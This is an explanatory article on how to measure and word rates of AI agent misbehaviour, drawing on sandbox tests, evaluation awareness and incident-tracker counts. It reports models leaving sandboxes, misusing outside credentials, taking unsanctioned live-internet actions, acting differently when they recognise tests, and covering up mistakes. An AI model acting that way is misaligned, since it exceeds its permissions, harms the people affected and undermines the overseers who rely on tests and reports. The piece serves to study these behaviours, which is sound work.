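| Coding tasks that require crossing a simulated sandbox boundary | An attempt to cross it | 59% of runs | Anthropic |
| Routine tasks in a weakened sandbox | Using outside credentials or files | 39% of scenarios | Help Net Security |
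| Hacking exercise with live internet access | At least one unsanctioned action | 21% of runs | AISI |
| Simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack | Carrying out the attack | 0% of runs | Anthropic |

None of these figures is the overall misalignment rate of Mythos 5. In the first test, an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic warns that the rate is probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The 0% might be due to some feature of the simulation rather than good behaviour.

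Even within one test, the rate depends on what counts as a failure. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful left outside. They distinguish leaving the sandbox from what the model does once outside. Recent Claude models left the sandbox in roughly 20% to 33% of cases, but once outside they misbehaved much less often than earlier models had. If the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 comes from the same test, as seems likely, counting every departure from the sandbox would give a rate at least six times higher than counting only improper use.

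Turning a test rate into a field rate requires one more number:

field rate = share of real tasks that present the same temptation × rate of failure when it is present

For example, if a model misused a way out of a sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks where one was available and would help with the job, the overall failure rate would depend on how common those tasks were. At one real task in 10,000, there would be about three failures per million tasks. At one in 100, there would be about 310. Nobody has published how common such tasks are. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its hacking simulation, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in ordinary use.

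Field counts and test rates are therefore best used together, although dividing one by the other doesn't produce a meaningful figure. A field count can show that a behaviour happens outside tests and which circumstances lead to it, and a test can then recreate those circumstances to measure how often different models misbehave.

### When a model recognises the test

A misbehaviour rate measured in tests applies to ordinary use only if the model would behave the same way there. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can raise or lower the measured rate.

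A model that notices a test may behave better than usual, which makes the rate too low, or worse, because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the model regarded the situation as at least partly fake in every run with severely harmful conduct. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in its reasoning in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The exercise was in fact a simulation, so the 82% may overstate how often the model would mistreat people it believed to be real. However, Mythos 5 had previously mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

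Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts showed such signs, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, and cheema argues that readers therefore cannot adjust the results.

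Suppose a model fails in 30 of 1,000 test runs, or 3%, and recognises 430 of the runs as tests. The rate that matters for ordinary use is the failure rate in the other 570 runs. Without a breakdown of failures by whether the model recognised the test, that rate could be anywhere from 0%, if all 30 failures happened in the recognised runs, to 5.3%, if none did.

The range gets much wider as recognition becomes more common. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. That is a looser standard than Anthropic's, since a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. But if a model recognised 960 of the 1,000 runs as tests, and all 30 failures were in the other 40, the failure rate in those 40 would be 75%. If none were, it would be 0%. The overall rate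 would be 3% in both cases.

Testers should therefore report failures separately for runs in which the model showed signs of recognising the test and runs in which it didn't. This comparison would still be confounded, because the strangest scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise and the most likely to provoke misconduct. A better experiment would vary how realistic a scenario looks while keeping the task the same. Testers would still miss awareness that the model doesn't express and the tools don't detect.

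### How to word a rate

A published rate should include the counting unit, the denominator, the definition of failure and a range. It should also describe the conditions, because a test rate means little without them. The following form of words covers these points:

> In [setting and dates], [system] did [definition of failure] at least once in [number] of [total] [units], or [percentage] (95% interval [low] to [high]). The conditions were [conditions]. Of the affected [units], [number] clearly involved misalignment and [number] were unclear.

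For AISI's tests, the result could read:

In AISI's hacking exercises in July 2026, agents took at least one unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2% (95% interval 4.5% to 14.4%). The interval is too narrow because some runs were linked. AISI tested seven models with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. Nine of the ten affected runs involved Claude Mythos 5. Some prompts were faulty, and it is unclear how far the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

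In a one-sentence summary, it is accurate to write "agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test" but not "AI agents misbehave 8% of the time".

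## Comparing counts over time

Suppose a tracker records 100 episodes in both June and December, but the average number of failures per episode rises from 1.4 to 2.1. The episode count is unchanged, while the failure count rises from 140 to 210. A newspaper could accurately report that AI misbehaviour was flat, based on episodes, or that it rose 50%, based on failures.

The incident count measures how often something went wrong, and the failure count measures how many wrong acts there were. The average number of failures per incident shows how complicated a typical incident has become. This average is especially useful for tracking whether agents cover up their mistakes, because a cover-up adds a failure to an existing incident and leaves the incident count unchanged.

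Longer tasks could produce this pattern even if agents became no worse. After a first failure, the agent can try again or hide what it did at any remaining step. Suppose it adds a connected failure on 2% of those steps. With 20 steps left on average, an episode contains 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 failures, and with 55 steps left it contains 2.1. If users replace many short tasks with fewer long ones, the total amount of work and the number of first failures may both stay the same.

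If a tracker counts tasks that went wrong, rather than connected conduct, its total could even fall when the same number of steps is divided into fewer, longer tasks. Suppose an agent fails independently on 1% of steps. In 1,000 tasks of 10 steps each, about 96 will contain a failure. In 100 tasks of 100 steps each, about 63 will. The agent takes 10,000 steps and makes about 100 mistakes in both cases.

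The average can also rise because coders become more thorough or logs become more complete. A tracker can check for this by having its current staff recode a few dozen older episodes. If they find an average of 2.1 failures per episode where the original coders recorded 1.4, the agents may not have changed.

### The Loss of Control Observatory's figures

The best-known trend in this field comes from CLTR. The first three rows below come from the 2026 paper in which Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the Observatory's method, and the last three from figures reported by IT之家.

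| Period | Days | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 | 88 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 30 | 338 | 11.3 |

The paper's headline figure is a 4.9-fold rise in incidents between the first and last of its five months. The rise was far from steady, since the rate was still only 3.6 a day in the middle 88 days. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat incidents as independent, its 95% interval is roughly 3.8 to 6.4 times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' tests on the daily counts also give a clear result, though they can't show what caused the increase.

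July had almost twice as many incidents as June, but shows no increase over the 32 days to 12 March. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) supports its headline with only the June and July figures, but July's average was below the earlier peak of 10.5 incidents a day, set in March. The record came in the 30 days to 7 August, when the daily average was about 7% above that peak. A period that can end on any day has more chances to set a record than a calendar month does.

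The paper's figures are comparable with the later ones only if the counting method stayed the same. The definition seems not to have changed. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory counts cases with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour, which is also how the paper defines an incident. But two language models can apply the same definition differently, so the comparison is reliable only if CLTR also kept the same model and instructions.

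### Four explanations for the rise

The number of incidents in a tracker like the Observatory depends on three things:

recorded incidents = tasks given to agents × share of tasks that go wrong × share of bad episodes that somebody posts with evidence

A 4.9-fold increase in the count could come from more frequent misbehaviour, more tasks or more reporting. If people gave agents three times as many tasks and became 63% more likely to post about misbehaviour, the count would rise 4.9 times without any change in how often agents misbehave.

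The data are best suited to testing whether increased posting explains the rise in incidents. Posts that passed CLTR's first screening increased 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI in general increased 1.3-fold. Incidents per screened post still nearly tripled, so a general increase in complaints about AI can't explain the whole rise.

That adjustment could be too large or too small. If agents misbehaved more, people would have written more of the posts that pass the screening, so dividing by those posts removes part of a real increase. But users may also have learned to include better screenshots. Because CLTR's scoring requires evidence, this would raise the number of incidents faster than the number of posts, even if agents behaved the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention better evidence as a possible cause.

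The OECD makes a similar comparison with news coverage and finds the opposite trend. AI incidents have been getting more media attention, but their share of all AI news has fallen. This doesn't contradict CLTR, because the OECD covers many other kinds of harm, but it does show that a count can rise while falling relative to the amount of attention.

The data can't separate the other three explanations, which are more agents in use, more capable models and changes in how agents behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several launches during the five months they studied, including the OpenClaw framework in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. A launch can bring in new users, let existing users attempt harder tasks, and change how the agent behaves, all in the same week. More capable models also tend to get more access to files and accounts, which gives them more opportunities to do damage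 even if they are no more inclined to misuse that access.

CLTR's existing records name the model involved, so it could check whether incidents with models that were already available in October rose as quickly as the rest. If they did, the conduct of new models couldn't be the main explanation for the increase. But people move from old models to new ones, so a proper comparison needs usage figures from the companies. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the Observatory's cases for 2026, so the most useful figure would be the number of coding tasks.

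Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They write that their method can't reliably track changes in how inclined models are to scheme, but they think it can indicate whether incidents are becoming more common. Even that weaker claim depends on people continuing to notice and post about the same share of incidents.

The series also counts each merged episode once, so it can't show whether the number of failures per episode is rising. July's 306 incidents might contain 400 failures or 900. Eastern Eye reports that, according to the Observatory, a growing share of incidents are more severe because of the degree of deception or misalignment. This might reflect more compound episodes, but one elaborate lie could also get a high rating. CLTR's software already rates misalignment and covertness separately for each post, so the Observatory could publish the share of each month's incidents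 that involve both.

### When an episode happened and when it was recorded

According to two consecutive roundups by Atherton, the AI Incident Database added 109 incident numbers between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July. This is a 36% increase in how many incidents the database's editors catalogued, but Atherton notes that the 109 records don't all describe events from the same three months.

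To measure a trend in episodes, a tracker should arrange them by the date of the conduct. Recent months will then show too few episodes until the late reports arrive. Suppose a tracker eventually finds 100 episodes for every month, but only 60 of them within 30 days of the month's end. A chart drawn at the end of July will show about 100 episodes for January and perhaps 60 for June, which looks like an improvement. It's better to compare months at the same age, for example by using each month's count as it stood 60 days after the month ended.

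### How crime statistics handled new rules

When American police began to switch to NIBRS, some feared that their towns would seem to have a crime wave, because the new system counted the lesser offences that the hierarchy rule had left out. Rantala and the FBI tested this by applying both rules to the same records, and the difference in 2014 was only about 2%. Comparing a town's last year in the old system with its first year in the new one instead would have mixed the effect of the rule with any real change in crime.

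The FBI also continued its national series by converting NIBRS records into summary form. The reverse isn't possible, because you can't tell from a monthly total of assaults how many involved a burglary. A long series therefore has to use the least detailed counting rule in its history, unless someone recounts from the original documents.

England and Wales had a much larger break in April 2002, when all police forces there adopted the National Crime Recording Standard. It required them to record any crime a victim reported unless they had credible evidence that it hadn't happened. Some forces had previously asked for more proof. Recorded violence jumped, although the national crime survey showed no similar rise.

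The Home Office estimated that the standard added about 10% to all recorded crime in its first year, and more than 20% to violence against the person. The published total rose by 7%. Dividing 1.07 by 1.10 gives 0.97, an estimated real fall of about 3%. The effect continued after the first year because forces took time to apply the standard consistently.

The Home Office had handled an earlier change more neatly. When it extended its list of offences in April 1998, it published the following year's figures under both sets of rules. The total was about 4.5 million crimes under the old rules and 5.1 million, or 14% more, under the new ones. Violence against the person more than doubled, largely because it now included common assault. A 14% adjustment to the violence figures would have been far too small, so the published comparison for each type of crime mattered more than the one for the total.

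### Changing a tracker's rules

AI trackers will have to change their rules more often than the police do, because agents and their failures are changing quickly. A tracker that changes its categories, classifier or boundary rule could use this procedure:

1. **Keep the old rule usable.** Save the definitions, the instructions to coders, and the name and version of any language model.
2. **Code an overlap period both ways.** Apply both rules to the same raw reports, including those the old rule rejected, since the new rule may accept some of them. Each coder should work without seeing the other result.
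3. **Publish both totals and the ratio between them.** Give a separate ratio for each failure type, with a range.
4. **Recode old records where the evidence allows.** If there are too many, take a random sample from each year. If only a single label survives, leave the record as it is.
5. **Mark the break.** End one line on the chart and start another, with the date and the reason. Don't publish a percentage change across the break unless both figures follow the same rule.

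Making one change at a time also helps. If a tracker introduces a new classifier and a new boundary rule on the same day, a single overlap period shows only their combined effect.

A change of classifier is the easiest change to overlook, because the written definitions can stay the same. In CLTR's 2026 paper, for example, 516 of the 698 incidents scored five, the lowest score that counted. A new model that scored every post one point lower would leave 182 incidents, a fall of 74%. One that scored every post a point higher would add the posts that had scored four.

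Models do differ in this way in practice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested nine models on the same 52 posts, and only four reached what they call substantial agreement with the human reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6, the model they chose, gave nearly the same scores when they ran it again, so keeping the same model keeps counts comparable over time. But AI companies retire old models, so a tracker has to score the same posts with both the old and new models before the old one becomes unavailable.

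The overlap needs to be large enough to detect the difference. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot study compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. Ten incidents are reasonable for a first look at which models are worth using, but one changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points, which would look like a major change between two years.

### Why a fixed ratio can fail

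Suppose the tracker from the start of this section used to count every failure as a separate incident. In June it switches to counting connected failures as one incident, and it codes that month under both rules. It finds 100 episodes, 80 with one failure and 20 with three, so the old rule gives 140 incidents and the new rule gives 100. The tracker publishes the ratio of the old count to the new one, which is 1.4.

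That ratio is an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 1.24 to 1.56 from 100 episodes. Coding 400 episodes both ways would narrow the interval to about 1.32 to 1.48.

The larger problem is that the ratio depends on how many episodes are compound. If a share c of episodes have m failures each and the rest have one, then:

failures per episode = 1 + c(m − 1)

Suppose the true number of episodes stays at 100 a month, but the share that are compound rises from 10% in January to 20% in June and 55% in December. Each compound episode has three failures.

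| | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound episodes | 10 | 20 | 55 |
| Old rule (every failure) | 120 | 140 | 210, but nobody counts them |
| New rule (every episode) | 100, but nobody counts them | 100 | 100 |
| Missing figure, estimated with the ratio of 1.4 | 86 episodes | None missing | 140 failures |

Dividing January's 120 failures by 1.4 gives 86 episodes, so the adjusted series shows a 17% rise in episodes between January and June that never happened. Multiplying December's 100 episodes by 1.4 gives 140 failures, the same as in June, which hides a 50% increase. Both errors occur even though the correction is based on careful overlap coding.

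American crime statistics were less exposed to this, because the two rules gave nearly the same totals for the seven main offences. When the ratio is 1.02, even a large change in the extra 2% barely affects the trend, but when it is 1.4, a change in the extra 40% can create or hide one.

Converting simple and compound episodes separately can improve the correction. A simple episode counts once under both rules, and a compound one counts three times under the old rule. For December, this gives 45 + 55 × 3 = 210 failures, which is correct. The method requires knowing which of the tracker's episodes are compound, and it works only if the number of failures in a typical compound episode stays the same.

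A safer approach is to repeat the overlap. Every three months, the staff could code a random sample of new episodes under both the old and new rules, and publish the ratio next to the earlier ones. If the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.1, they will know that episodes are becoming more complicated, which they could not learn from the incident count alone.
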